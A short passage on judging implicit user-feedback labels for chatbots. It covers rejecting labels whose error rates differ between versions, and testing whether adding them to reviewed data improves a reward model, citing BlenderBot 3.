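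A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot should reject the labels if differences in the labeller's errors could account for the result. A recorded gap of 2 points is weak evidence of a real difference when the labeller's sensitivity may differ by 10 points between the versions, as in the example of the chatbot that asks "Did that work?"

Labels that pass these tests may still add nothing to what the human reviews provide. For BlenderBot 3, a model trained on crowdworkers' judgments beat one trained on more than four times as many user ratings. A developer with a few thousand reviewed responses should train one reward model on those alone and another with the implicit labels added, then compare the two on reviewed responses held out from training. If the second isn't better, the developer should leave the implicit labels out.
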